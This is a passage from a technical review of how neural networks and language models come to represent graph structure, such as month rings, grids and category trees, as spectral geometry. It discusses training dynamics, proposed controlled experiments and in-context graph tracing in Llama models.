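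They showed that the same network can also fit the same data with a lookup. When they froze the embeddings at random values and trained only the middle matrix, the network still memorised every edge. Neither the data nor the architecture forced the network to use geometry, yet geometry appeared when the embeddings were trained. They call this the memorisation puzzle and test four possible explanations.

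The networks learned the geometry from edges alone, so it did not require a long-range task that might reward it. Geometry also appeared with 512 dimensions for 15 nodes, without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or dropout (the random removal of activations during training), so a lack of capacity to store the edges in a lookup table is unlikely to explain it.

The lookup is probably not harder for training to find than the geometry. With frozen embeddings, training found the lookup in as few as two steps at a learning rate of 0.1, whereas the geometry took about 200 steps at rates of 0.01 and 0.001. The gap is large, though the comparison is imperfect because a rate of 0.1 was too high for the geometry to form.

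The remaining candidate explanation for why models learn geometry is that it describes the data in fewer bits than a lookup does. By the formulas of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, a lookup for the 15-node cycle needs about 59 bits if it stores each edge in one direction and 117 if it stores both, while positions in a plane need about 87. Geometry is therefore the shorter description only when the data contain both directions. Small transformers still learned geometry from data with only one direction, so description length in bits does not explain it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether a subtler measure of simplicity would.

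The scale of the initial embeddings strongly affected the learned geometry. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and no regularisation, initial values with a standard deviation of 0.02 produced a weak but visible ring. When the standard deviation was raised to 1 and everything else stayed the same, the network learned a lookup, with nearly perpendicular vectors spread evenly over all the modes. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 or adding strong weight decay restored the geometry.

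The network memorised the same training data in both runs, but a ring formed in only one. The data graph is therefore not sufficient to cause the geometry, just as the text was not sufficient in the LSTM comparison. The graph determines which waves the vectors can follow, but whether they do depends on the learning process. If a retrained network lacks the predicted circle, it might have stored the same statistics as a lookup, so the experimenter needs to test for that before rejecting the spectral account.

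### When compression and the task matter

In the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, the ring of twelve features disappeared when the network had twelve dimensions, whereas the ring in the linear edge-trained network remained with 512. The tasks explain much of this difference. An autoencoder can reproduce its input perfectly by giving each feature its own axis, but an edge-trained network has to predict a node's neighbours, and separate axes alone do not help it do that.

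Prieto and colleagues also explain why weight decay favours a circle. An autoencoder without a non-linear step does best by projecting the features onto their first m principal components, where m is its number of dimensions. The squares of its weights then add up to m. If a network instead gives each of d features its own direction and filters out the interference between them, the sum is about d. For twelve features, the sum is 2 for a plain circle and about 12 for separate directions, so a penalty on large weights pushes the network towards the circle.

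The same effect appeared with Wikipedia text. Words with related meanings formed clear clusters in an autoencoder with 200 dimensions and weaker clusters in one with 800. Weight decay restored the clear clusters. The text was the same in each case, so the training settings affected how much of the data's structure appeared in the vectors.

A task can also reward a spectral arrangement directly. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths on graphs with up to ten nodes. Each prompt listed a graph's edges and named a start and a target. They relabelled the nodes and shuffled the edges every time, so no label could acquire a fixed position. The best models found a shortest path in 99.4% of test cases, on graphs that did not appear in training.

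Since the prompts listed edges, Cohen and colleagues compared the network's vector for each edge after the first layer with the modes of the line graph. This graph has a node for every edge of the original graph and links two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. Distances between edge vectors agreed closely with distances in the slowest modes, with a cosine similarity between 0.91 and 0.93 for models with one, two or four attention heads, and 0.83 for eight heads. These figures are the best of 400 combinations of up to 20 modes and 20 principal components, so they somewhat overstate the match. Also, because distances are never negative, even unrelated lists of distances can have a fairly high cosine similarity, depending on how one rescales them.

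They used this to write a path-finding program that computes the line graph's modes and repeatedly moves along the edge closest to the target in the space of those modes. The program solved 99.3% of the test cases, so a spectral arrangement is useful for finding paths, and task demands are a serious alternative to the spectral account here. The training data contained no fixed graph whose statistics could have shaped the vectors, so the network must have learned a procedure for arranging the edges of whatever graph the prompt supplied.

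### Editing a trained ring

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained one network on several graphs. They arranged the same 2,048 entities on three rings, in a different random order on each. Each relation token specified a ring, a direction and a distance of one to four places. The training sequences alternated entities with relations, as in "entity 5, two places clockwise on ring I, entity 912". The network, a two-layer transformer, recalled 94% to 99% of these facts, depending on the ring.

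For a given relation, plots of the activations showed the entities in the order of a ring. The orders were random, so the tokens could not have suggested them, and the different orders of the same entities act as controls for one another. However, the plots used Isomap, which can produce a ring from local similarity. The network's accuracy is better evidence that it had learned more than the individual facts, since it correctly answered between 79% and 94% of questions that combined two relations in ways it had not seen.

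Nishi and colleagues then changed single facts with knowledge-editing methods, which adjust a trained network's weights to give a new answer to a chosen question. Accuracy on the facts that the method was supposed to preserve fell by about 2 percentage points when the new answer was one place from the old one on the ring, and by about 75 points when it was four places away. Their distortion measure, which compares all distances between entities before and after the edit, rose from 1.8 to about 27. In Llama 3 8B, edits to the order of the months also broke up the month ring, and more so when the false answers were further from the correct ones.

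These experiments edit the weights and leave the training data unchanged. They support a link between damaged geometry and lost ability, though an edit could also harm each separately, and the researchers do not claim a formal proof. The experiments provide no evidence that the data produced the ring. Testing that would require changing the same fact in the training sequences and training again. If a retrained network kept a smooth ring while an edited one lost it, the editing method would have caused the damage, not the new fact.

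### Hidden states as a rival prediction

The spectral account starts from pairs of tokens, whereas *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hidden process that generates the sequence. This process emits tokens as it moves between states that the reader never sees. After reading some of the tokens, an ideal predictor would assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities is called a belief state or, more generally, a predictive vector. The rival prediction is that a network's activations have the geometry of these vectors.

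Shai and colleagues ran five hidden processes in parallel and combined their outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the tokens revealed that there were five processes. A network that tracked all combinations of hidden states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each process separately would need 5 × 2 = 10. In a four-layer transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. Tracking all combinations would have needed 135 dimensions to account for the same share. A linear formula recovered the predictive vector of each process, and the five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces.

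The embedding table had about 12 dimensions of noticeable size. Both the rival and the spectral account predict this, so it doesn't favour the rival. When independent processes produce the parts of each token, pair probabilities multiply across processes, so PMI values add. Three of the processes have three possible outputs and two have four. The centred PMI table therefore has at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 modes. M* approximates PMI, so it should have roughly the same leading modes.

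The activations distinguish the two accounts better. A table of pair counts gives one vector per token, while the predictive vector depends on the whole context, so the same token can have different positions after different beginnings. M* therefore cannot predict the full set of activations in this experiment, though it may still be relevant to each token's average position.

In a plain walk on a graph, the current token reveals the hidden state completely, so under the rival account the predictive vectors for a 15-node cycle are 15 equally distant points in 14 dimensions. The Node2Vec model instead arranged the nodes in a circle in two dimensions. That model cannot predict the next node accurately, so its result does not fairly refute an account of networks that predict well. But it does show that the hidden process alone cannot explain the circles that edge-trained networks form.

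Even in the networks of Shai and colleagues, the learning process favoured one arrangement over others that the data allowed, as it did with the choice between lookup and geometry. They replaced a share of the tokens with random ones, which created dependencies between the five processes that tracking each process separately does not capture. With 20% of the tokens replaced, the transformer still used close to ten dimensions, although using more would have allowed better predictions. The ten-dimensional pattern was less distinct in wider recurrent networks.

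A walker with momentum would give a sharper test. It would move around the twelve-month ring, continuing in its current direction 90% of the time. Over a long walk it takes as many steps clockwise as anticlockwise, so its counts of adjacent pairs match those of an ordinary random walk. But an ideal predictor also tracks direction. If the activations for each month split into two groups by direction, they contain hidden-state information that adjacent pairs do not supply. If the average position of each month still lies on a circle, both accounts describe part of the geometry.

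### A protocol with paired graphs

The step-five ring is a good test for a model that has already learned the calendar order. For a network trained from scratch, whose randomly initialised tokens have no preferred order, it is only the calendar ring with its nodes relabelled. Two graphs with the same number of nodes and edges but different shapes make a more informative comparison.

Take 25 nodes. In one graph they form a 5-by-5 grid that wraps around in both directions. In the other they form a ring on which each node has links to the nodes one and two places away on either side. Every node in both graphs has four neighbours, so all tokens are equally frequent and each graph has 50 edges. The Laplacians nevertheless have quite different modes:

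| | Wrap-around grid | Ring with second neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest non-constant modes | Four, eigenvalue 1.38 | Two, eigenvalue 0.31 |
| Next modes | Four, eigenvalue 2.76 | Two, eigenvalue 1.18 |
| Predicted arrangement | Two circles at right angles | One circle |

Each node should also have a self-link as frequent as each of its other links, to keep zigzag modes from becoming the leading modes in networks that can represent them. The experimenter trains both networks from the same initial weights. If frequency, architecture or initial weights determined the geometry, it would be the same for both graphs.

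Retraining from the same initial weights with the tokens randomly reassigned to nodes tests whether the vectors reflect the graph or just the initialisation. The comparison with the modes should use the new assignment and, as a control, the old one.

**Graded edge weights.** On the wrap-around grid, the experimenter can make vertical steps w times as frequent as horizontal ones while keeping all nodes equally frequent. The slowest vertical waves then have eigenvalue 1.38w and the slowest horizontal ones 1.38, so the vertical circle should lead when w is below 1 and the horizontal circle when w is above 1. Runs at w = 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.25 and 2 would test for this crossover. If the geometry depended only on which edges exist, it would be the same at every w.

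**Removing one mode.** On the ring of twelve months, the once-a-year waves contribute 0.144 × cos(30°*a*) to the probability of a move between months *a* places apart. Subtracting this would make some probabilities negative. Mixing in uniformly random pairs prevents this if they make up at least 63.4% of the data. The control data contain the same share of random pairs but keep the once-a-year waves. A single-table model trained on the control data should mainly show the calendar circle. Without those waves in the data, the model's leading waves should go around twice a year, which puts January and July at the same point.

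This edit removes the waves from the transition probabilities, the matrix used in the Node2Vec analysis. It does not remove them from M*, because M* is not a linear function of those probabilities. In M*, the waves' eigenvalue changes from about 2.4 to −2.2. A word2vec model with two embedding tables could still learn the waves.

**Seeds and initial scale.** Every condition needs several random seeds. At least one should use large initial embeddings and a low learning rate, a combination that produced a lookup on the cycle. If a network trained this way memorises the graph without forming the predicted geometry, the experimenter has separated the effect of the data from the effect of learning.

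The studies in this section cover parts of this protocol:

| Step | Closest experiment | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Paired graphs | Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained on four small graphs | The graphs differ in size, and only the cycle has equal degrees |
| Shuffled labels | Nishi and colleagues used random orders; Cohen and colleagues relabelled every example | A second assignment from the same initial weights |
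| Graded edge weights | Shai and colleagues varied the share of random tokens | A change in the order of a graph's modes |
| Removal of one mode | Noroozizadeh and colleagues weakened the zigzag with self-links | Removal of a slow mode with the others left in place |
| Initial scale | Noroozizadeh and colleagues compared two scales on the cycle | The same comparison on paired graphs |

The networks for 25 nodes are tiny, so the full protocol would take very little computing time. Recording the vectors throughout training would also show the order in which the modes appear, which would further test the spectral account.

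## Following the geometry during training

The spectral account predicts both the final shape of the geometry and when each part of it should form. A network that starts from small random weights should learn the modes in order of eigenvalue, largest first. On the calendar ring, the months should spread into a circle before the circle bends into a saddle. To check this, a researcher saves copies of the network's weights (checkpoints) during training and measures the geometry in each.

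### How one mode grows

The prediction comes from the word-embedding model in which training brings the inner products WWᵀ close to M*. Take a mode with eigenvalue λ, and let s be the extent of the embeddings along it. Its strength v = s² is its current contribution to WWᵀ, which should end at λ. Gradient descent changes s in proportion both to s itself and to the remaining gap. In suitable units of time, ds/dt = ½s(λ − v), and because v = s²,

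dv/dt = v(λ − v)

Growth is slow while v is small, speeds up, and slows again as the gap closes. From an initial strength v₀, the solution is the S-shaped curve

v(t) = λ ÷ [1 + (λ/v₀ − 1)e^(−λt)]

A mode with eigenvalue λ and initial strength v₀ reaches half its final strength at t = ln(λ/v₀ − 1)/λ. If two modes both start at 0.01, the one with eigenvalue 4 reaches half strength at t = ln(399)/4 ≈ 1.50, and the one with eigenvalue 1 at t = ln(99) ≈ 4.60.

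| Time | Strength of the mode with λ = 4 | Strength of the mode with λ = 1 | First mode's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 98% |
| 3.00 | 3.99 | 0.17 | 96% |
| 4.60 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 89% |
| 10.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 80% |

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived the same curve, apart from a factor of two in the unit of time, for a network that learns the properties of items, such as that a canary can fly. Their network is linear but has two layers of trainable weights. A mode's strength is the product of two weights, one from each layer, so neither layer can grow quickly while the other is small. With a single layer, the strength grows at the rate λ − v, and every mode that starts near zero reaches half its final strength at about t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whatever its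 eigenvalue. The timing therefore depends on the network as well as the data.

The formula assumes the embeddings start aligned with the modes of M*. Karkada and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper, without a complete proof, that very small random initial weights produce the same curves, because the embeddings turn towards the leading modes while they are still short. On Wikipedia text, their approximated model followed the predicted curves closely, even with fairly large initial weights. Word2vec showed the same pattern, with some mixing between modes.

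Unequal starting strengths can change the order. In the example, the weaker mode would reach its halfway point as early as the stronger one if it started at 0.18 instead of 0.01. In Noroozizadeh and colleagues' analysis, which starts from long vectors, fast waves fade first instead of slow waves growing first.

### Broad categories before narrow ones

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. Each entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 otherwise, and the column's average is then subtracted. Because the table is rectangular, its patterns come in pairs, one over words and one over contexts, and each pair has a singular value instead of an eigenvalue. If training minimises squared error from small initial weights, the network learns each pattern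 at a time inversely proportional to its singular value. For cross-entropy, the paper has experiments but no proof.

In one experiment, a two-layer transformer learned sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By epoch 20 (20 passes through the training data), it distinguished animals from plants. Narrower categories, such as organisms that live in water, emerged between epochs 40 and 200. Saxe and colleagues derived the same coarse-to-fine order for data with a tree structure. For data with a ring structure, their theory implies that a network learns waves in order from lowest to highest frequency.

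### Expansion and contraction in language models

Full-sized language models do not simply add one mode after another. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of models with public checkpoints. They took the last layer's vector for the final token of each of many text sequences and measured the effective rank of the set. If principal component i has a share pᵢ of the variance, the effective rank is

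exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is 10 for ten equal components and 1 for a single component. It fell quickly at the start of training, rose two- to threefold, then fell again, while the prediction error declined almost steadily. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training.

The linear model can account for part of this. In the two-mode example, the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.1 as the stronger mode comes to dominate, then rises to 1.65 as the weaker one grows. An early collapse followed by an expansion is therefore consistent with the linear model, although in the real models the collapse also happened while the learning rate was rising. The later contraction is harder to explain, because in the linear model each mode stops growing once it reaches its eigenvalue.

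Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small model trained with cross-entropy. The contraction disappeared if they made all classes equally common or gave the model as many dimensions as classes. With squared error, the representations only expanded. So the contraction depends on the loss and token frequency. The derivation of the growth curve uses a different loss and leaves out token frequency. Modes may still appear in the order of their eigenvalues, but we can't assume their relative strengths then settle at the predicted values.

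Effective rank measures how many directions the vectors use but not which ones, so these results do not show when any particular mode formed. Li and colleagues did find a clue about timing when they compared Pythia's probabilities for quiz answers with counts of short word sequences in the training text, mostly up to five tokens long. The agreement rose during the expansion, peaked near its end and then levelled off or fell slightly. If the month circle comes from short-range word counts, it should have formed by the end of the expansion. A circle that formed only during the contraction would suggest a different source. The public checkpoints would make this fairly easy to test, but the result would still be correlational, as Li and colleagues say most of their own findings are.

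### Geometry that appears early and fades

In *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis isolate the problem that a long context usually has only one continuation. In their three artificial languages, every context has exactly one label. Theory predicts that a network trained long enough on such data will place all labels equally far apart, regardless of meaning, which is called neural collapse.

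In the simplest language, each input has an ID number, a colour word and a shape word. For example, the input "768 dark-red small-circle" has the label "red circle". There are two colours, four shapes and 800 examples, each with its own ID. At epoch 30, the similarity between two examples closely followed the number of attributes they shared, with a correlation of nearly 1 in some models. By epoch 10,000, the labels had moved towards equal spacing. The larger models showed both effects more strongly, so the early geometry was not due to a lack of dimensions.

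A table of individual input words and labels predicts the early geometry. In this table, "dark-red" occurs with all four red labels, and "small-circle" occurs with both circle labels. If we ignore the IDs and assume that the colour and shape words are equally common within their categories, the contrast between red and blue has a singular value 1.41 times that of the contrasts between shapes. The contrasts that would make all eight labels equidistant have a singular value of zero. A table of whole contexts and labels cannot explain the early geometry, because it predicts equal spacing from the start. The eight labels are equally common, so that table's seven non-constant modes have equal singular values.

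This weakens the objection that the spectral account cannot apply when every context is unique, since the words inside the contexts still recur. It also means the experiment cannot separate word counts from meaning. The inner product of two labels' columns in the word–label table is proportional to the number of attributes the labels share, which is how Zhao and colleagues define semantic similarity.

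The fading has a different cause. Zhao and colleagues built a simpler model that adds up the vectors of the input words and rescales the sum to a fixed length. This model showed the same early geometry and later collapse. When trained on the same data without the rescaling, it kept the semantic arrangement.

In the most complex language, brackets determine which earlier word controls the label, so word counts predict the label less reliably. The semantic geometry peaked later in this language, and the narrowest models kept more of it. All three experiments used many passes over a small dataset. Language models train on most of their text only a few times, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the geometry in language models would ever start to fade.

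### Making the order change

Even if a network learns modes in exactly the predicted order, the evidence is still observational, because nobody has changed the eigenvalues. Other explanations often predict the same order.

Class frequency could also explain the order of learning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a model on two common classes, each with many contexts, and two rare classes with one context each. The model separated the common classes by step 13, began to recognise the rare ones around step 30 and told them apart by step 55. This order matches that of the singular values, but classes with more contexts also have larger singular values, so the result is equally consistent with the model learning common classes first. The small model of Li and colleagues also learned frequent classes first.

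A general bias towards simplicity could also explain why a network learns broad distinctions first. Several studies have found that networks learn simple properties of their data, such as averages, before more complex ones. A network with a built-in bias towards broad distinctions would separate animals from plants first on almost any data.

The experimenter can test what determines the order by changing the eigenvalues and checking whether the order changes too. In the tree of eight species from the earlier section, each species has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.6 with the other species in its group, and 0 with species in the other kingdom. The experimenter trains one network with an entry of 0.3 between different groups in the same kingdom, and another with −0.3. In the second dataset, species from different groups within a kingdom occur together less often than expected by chance, but all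 species remain equally frequent. Other words in the text can make up the difference in counts.

| Contrast | Eigenvalue and half-rise time with 0.3 | Eigenvalue and half-rise time with −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Between kingdoms | 2.2, at 2.45 | 1.0, at 4.60 |
| Between groups in a kingdom | 1.0, at 4.60 | 2.2, at 2.45 |
| Between species in a group | 0.4, at 9.16 | 0.4, at 9.16 |

The spectral account predicts that the upper two rows swap. Frequency gives no reason for a swap, and a fixed preference for broad categories predicts that kingdoms come first in both networks. (If "simple" just means "has a large eigenvalue", the simplicity bias is the spectral account under another name.)

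Saxe and colleagues calculated the effect of such changes in their theory to explain why people often learn a middle-level category such as "bird" before "animal" or "robin". Negative similarity between the categories at one level raises that level's singular values and lowers those of broader levels. Making the same change to the data for a transformer trained with cross-entropy would test whether its learning order also follows the data.

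### Switching the graph midway

An experimenter can also change the graph during training and measure how long the representations take to reorganise. The calendar ring and the step-five ring suit this test well. If the co-occurrence counts include pairs one and two steps apart, the one-cycle waves have an eigenvalue of 10.60 on the calendar ring and 0.20 on the step-five ring, and the five-cycle waves have the reverse. All other modes have the same eigenvalue on both rings, so they should remain unchanged when the graph changes and can serve as a control.

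Because the two rings also share their modes, the growth equation applies to each mode before and after the switch. In a new single-table model trained on the step-five ring, the five-cycle waves start at 0.01 and reach half strength at t = 0.66. In a model first fully trained on the calendar ring, they reach half strength only 0.37 after the switch, because the calendar data have already raised them to 0.20.

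The calendar circle meanwhile shrinks, quickly at first and then slowly. The star overtakes it 0.28 after the switch, when both have a strength of about 2.8. Just before that, the combined strength of the two patterns drops to less than half its earlier value, so the months should move closer together before spreading out in the new order. Traces of the calendar should remain for some time, since the old circle still has five times its final strength at 1.0 after the switch.

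The prediction changes if the counts include only pairs one step apart, because the five-cycle waves then have an eigenvalue of −5.94 on the calendar ring and 5.94 on the step-five ring. A single-table model trained on the calendar shrinks these waves exponentially, so each extra unit of time before the switch adds about one unit to the recovery time. Random variation between training batches would limit the shrinkage in practice. Still, longer training on the old graph should speed up the reorganisation with the wide window and delay it with the narrow one, and neither frequency nor a simplicity bias would obviously produce that reversal.

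The experiment needs two comparison networks, one that continues on the calendar ring and one that starts afresh on the step-five ring. The learning rate also needs care. It usually falls during training, which would slow the reorganisation for reasons unrelated to the graph. The experimenter can hold it constant or, with plain gradient descent, measure time as the running total of the learning rate instead of the number of steps. (A graph can also change within a prompt, but any reorganisation then has to happen without changes to the weights.)

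### Spacing and comparing checkpoints

Checkpoints that are too far apart can miss the order in which modes form. A mode takes ln(81)/λ to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength, which is 1.1 units of time for λ = 4 and 4.4 for λ = 1. If the experimenter saved the network only at t = 0 and t = 10, the two modes would appear to have formed together. Evenly spaced checkpoints also waste storage, because the early modes rise fastest. Saving a checkpoint each time the elapsed time has grown by 15% gives at least five during each of these rises. In the colour-and-shape experiment, the semantic geometry was already clear at epoch 30 of 10,000, before the first of a hundred evenly spaced checkpoints.

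The experimenter also has to follow the same mode from one checkpoint to the next. The second principal component at one checkpoint may be the third at another, and the coordinates can rotate. Both problems disappear if the experimenter measures the strength of each predicted mode φₘ directly. With G as the table of inner products between the centred vectors, that strength is

φₘᵀGφₘ

For modes that share an eigenvalue, such as the two waves of a circle, the strengths should be added. The cross-terms φₘᵀGφₙ should stay near zero if the modes grow independently, and large values indicate that the modes are mixing.

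A mode's share can fall without any decline in its strength, as in the two-mode example, where the stronger mode's share drops from 98% to 80%. Individual similarities can also be misleading. In the network of Saxe and colleagues, the prediction that a salmon can fly rises and then falls, although every mode's strength only grows, because the network learns what animals have in common before it learns the difference between birds and fish.

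A geometry can form during training and then fade, so a researcher who examines only the final model may wrongly conclude that the data never produced it. The choice of layer also matters, since Zhao and colleagues found that semantic structure could remain visible in earlier layers after it had weakened near the output. Later modes can also obscure earlier ones. Karkada and colleagues found that the direction for a grammatical relation, such as past tense to participle, became clearer at first as word embeddings gained modes, but that further modes could add more noise than signal.

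Slower learning can cause a similar mistake in a retraining experiment. Suppose that an edit to the text reduces a mode's eigenvalue from 4 to 1, and that training stops at t = 3. The mode then has a strength of 0.17 in the edited model and 3.99 in the original, a ratio of 4%. With enough further training, the ratio would have reached 25%. Someone with only the final checkpoints could easily report that the edit had removed the mode, when it had only weakened the mode and delayed its learning.

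## Supplying a new graph in the prompt

A prompt can supply new co-occurrence statistics to a trained language model without changing its weights. The experimenter chooses a graph, assigns a word to each node and writes the words in the order a random walk visits them. If the vectors for these words take on the shape of the graph, the training data cannot have specified that shape, because the experimenter chose it after training.

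Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced this task, which they called in-context graph tracing, in *ICLR* (in-context learning of representations). They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers.

### Walks on a grid, pairs on a ring

The first experiment used a 4-by-4 grid of sixteen common words, placed at random, with links between horizontal and vertical neighbours. Each prompt was a walk along these links, beginning, for example, "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The second experiment used a ring of ten fruits and vegetables. Its prompts consisted of random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk, so only every other step was certain to follow a link. The third used a hexagonal lattice of 30 words, in which each word had at most three neighbours.

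Because a word's activation vector changes with the preceding text, Park and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over the last 50 tokens, separately for each layer, and applied PCA to the averages. A single 50-step walk visits each corner of the grid only about twice on average and can easily miss a corner, so they ran one prompt starting from each node.

They defined accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid next words. When the walk was at "car", for instance, they added up the probabilities of its neighbours "bird", "egg" and "plane".

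### What changes as the prompt gets longer

Park and colleagues plotted the grid words at layer 26 after 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens, and the grid became clearer as the prompt grew. The ring also became clearer between 100 and 400 tokens. Earlier layers partly reflected the words' usual meanings. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, as they are in the graph.

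Accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts) reports an accuracy of about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens in a reproduction with the same model and grid. The Dirichlet energy, which measures how far apart linked words are, reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues found the same order in four other models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Gemma-2-9B. They conclude that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions.

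The order of events does not show that the predictions depend on the geometry, and a model can have the geometry and still predict badly. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, compared two versions of the task in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. In one, the walk was in the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The geometry was about equally good in both versions, but the models predicted valid words reliably only in the first.

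Lepori and colleagues also divided the energy by the sum of squared distances between all pairs of words to normalise it. On the 4-by-4 grid, randomly placed vectors would average 0.2, and an exact drawing with the two slowest Laplacian modes would score 0.037. The geometry usually improved as the prompt grew, but in OLMo 2 13B, the representations of 16 words on a line became ordered early in the prompt and lost that order much later, so measuring at a single prompt length can miss the effect.

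### When low energy produces the graph's modes

Park and colleagues suggest that the model in effect minimises the Dirichlet energy, and they prove what PCA would then show. Let H be the table of word vectors, with one row per word. It is a sum of patterns u₁, u₂ and so on over the words, each of length one and at right angles to the others, with sizes given by the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … The energy of the table is

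E(H) = Σ σₖ² E(uₖ)

The theorem rules out giving every word the same vector by requiring the first s singular values to be at least ε₁ > ε₂ > … > εₛ > 0. The energy is then lowest when every singular value is as small as the constraint allows and the patterns with the least energy have the largest singular values. The constant pattern has zero energy, so it has the largest singular value, followed by the slowest non-constant modes of the Laplacian in order. PCA subtracts the average vector, which removes the constant pattern, so the first two principal components are the two slowest non-constant modes. Plotting these modes against each other gives the graph's spectral embedding.

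On the ring of ten words, the slowest pair of waves has eigenvalue 0.382 and the next pair 1.382. With minimum singular values of 3, 2 and 1, the lowest possible energy is 9 × 0 + 4 × 0.382 + 1 × 0.382 = 1.91. Using the faster pair instead would raise it to 6.91. Two principal components thus require three constraints, one of which goes to the constant pattern. (The formal statement promises s components, but only s − 1 remain after centring.)

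The theorem does not explain why a language model would reduce the energy, or why its vectors would keep the required extent in several directions. Park and colleagues impose the constraint and do not derive it from the network. A falling energy also need not have reached the constrained minimum, so they compared the components with the predicted modes directly:

| Graph | First component and its mode | Second component and its mode |
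|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Hexagonal lattice | 0.745 | 0.755 |

These are absolute cosines. For sixteen words, a random pattern would average 0.21, so the grid result is far above chance. In the hexagonal lattice, only slightly more than half of each component's squared length lies along the predicted mode.

In both the ring and the grid, the two slowest modes share an eigenvalue, so the theorem determines only the plane they span. The cosines for these graphs therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes within that plane. Rotating the predicted axes by 45 degrees would reduce two perfect cosines to 0.71 but leave the principal angles unchanged. The ring figures come from layer 10, which Park and colleagues used because the ring was visible there, while the other figures come from the last layer.

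The plotted grid was wider in the middle than at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since a random walk visits the four central words twice as often as the corners. But the spectral embedding has the same distortion. Along one side of the grid, the slowest mode is proportional to 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so the middle gap is 1.41 times the outer ones. Unequal frequency may add to the distortion, but the plot alone is not evidence that it does.

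They also tentatively explain the sudden rise in accuracy. If the links seen so far form several separate pieces, a pattern that is constant within each piece has zero energy. The leading components would then separate the pieces without showing the layout inside them. A recognisable drawing would appear only once the pieces joined up.

This analogy could apply to the ring, where the prompt consists of separate pairs. The ten words become connected once nine of the ten links have appeared, which takes about 19 random pairs on average. The analogy fits the grid less well, because the prompt is a single walk and the words it has visited are always connected. Park and colleagues themselves call the analogy loose.

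### Weekdays in the wrong order

The words in the first experiments had no strong order of their own. To create a conflict, Park and colleagues took the seven days of the week, which already form a ring in language models, and linked them into a new ring where no day was next to its usual neighbours. The prompt consisted of random pairs of days from the new ring.

At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model's predictions followed the ordinary week only at first. This tendency soon weakened, and with more pairs the model came to predict neighbours on the new ring. The energy measured along the new ring fell in the third and fourth components.

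The two rings can coexist because the vectors for seven words can form more than one circle. After centring, the vectors have up to six dimensions, which hold waves with one, two and three cycles per week. If the new graph links each day to the days two places away, its slowest waves have three cycles per week and lie at right angles to the plane of the ordinary week, so the model can add the new ring without changing the old one. PCA ranks patterns by variance, not by their effect on the output, so the weekly ring can dominate the plot even when the predictions follow the new one.

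A ring in the third and fourth components can appear without any learning from the prompt. If similarity between days falls smoothly with their distance in the week, those components can already contain a twice-a-week wave, which places days three apart next to each other. If the new graph also linked days three apart, its ring could be visible before the model processed any of the pairs. Irregular orders are also a weak test with so few words. The weekly ring takes up the first two components, leaving only four dimensions, in which two random planes have an average squared cosine of one half.

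The changes during the prompt are better evidence than the final plot, because a pre-existing harmonic would not explain why the energy fell or the predictions switched. Placing the twelve months on the step-five ring would make the test cleaner. That ring's leading pattern has five cycles per year, which is among the weakest in the ordinary calendar geometry, so if it appeared in the third and fourth components, it could hardly be a harmonic of the calendar. A second prompt with pairs from the calendar ring would be the control.

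### Cause in the prompt, cause in the training data

These experiments show that statistics in a prompt can cause graph-like geometry in a language model whose weights stay fixed. The experimenter generated the sequence from the graph alone, so no hidden variable such as the season links the words. All the words were single tokens, and on the grid their meanings had no relation to their positions. The words on the ring were equally frequent, so differences in frequency cannot have produced the order.

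It is still unknown whether statistics in the training data produced the month circle in the same way. Training changes the stored vectors and weights, whereas reading a prompt changes only the activations. The two processes could favour slow modes for different reasons. Their similar results are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because many processes produce slow waves.

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, derive spectral geometry for a graph supplied in the prompt, without any training step. In their simplified transformer, attention repeatedly averages over words chosen by the identity of the current word, and patterns that vary slowly along the graph come to dominate. They assume the attention patterns, so the proof does not explain how training produced them. Still, it means a network can represent these slowly varying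 patterns without fitting its weights to a co-occurrence matrix for that graph.

Public training checkpoints could help separate the two processes. A researcher would test each checkpoint for the ordinary month circle and for the ability to form a new ring from a prompt. If the month circle appeared first, the process behind the prompt geometry could not have been necessary for it. If the ability to form a new ring appeared first, both explanations would remain open.

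### Controls for prompt experiments

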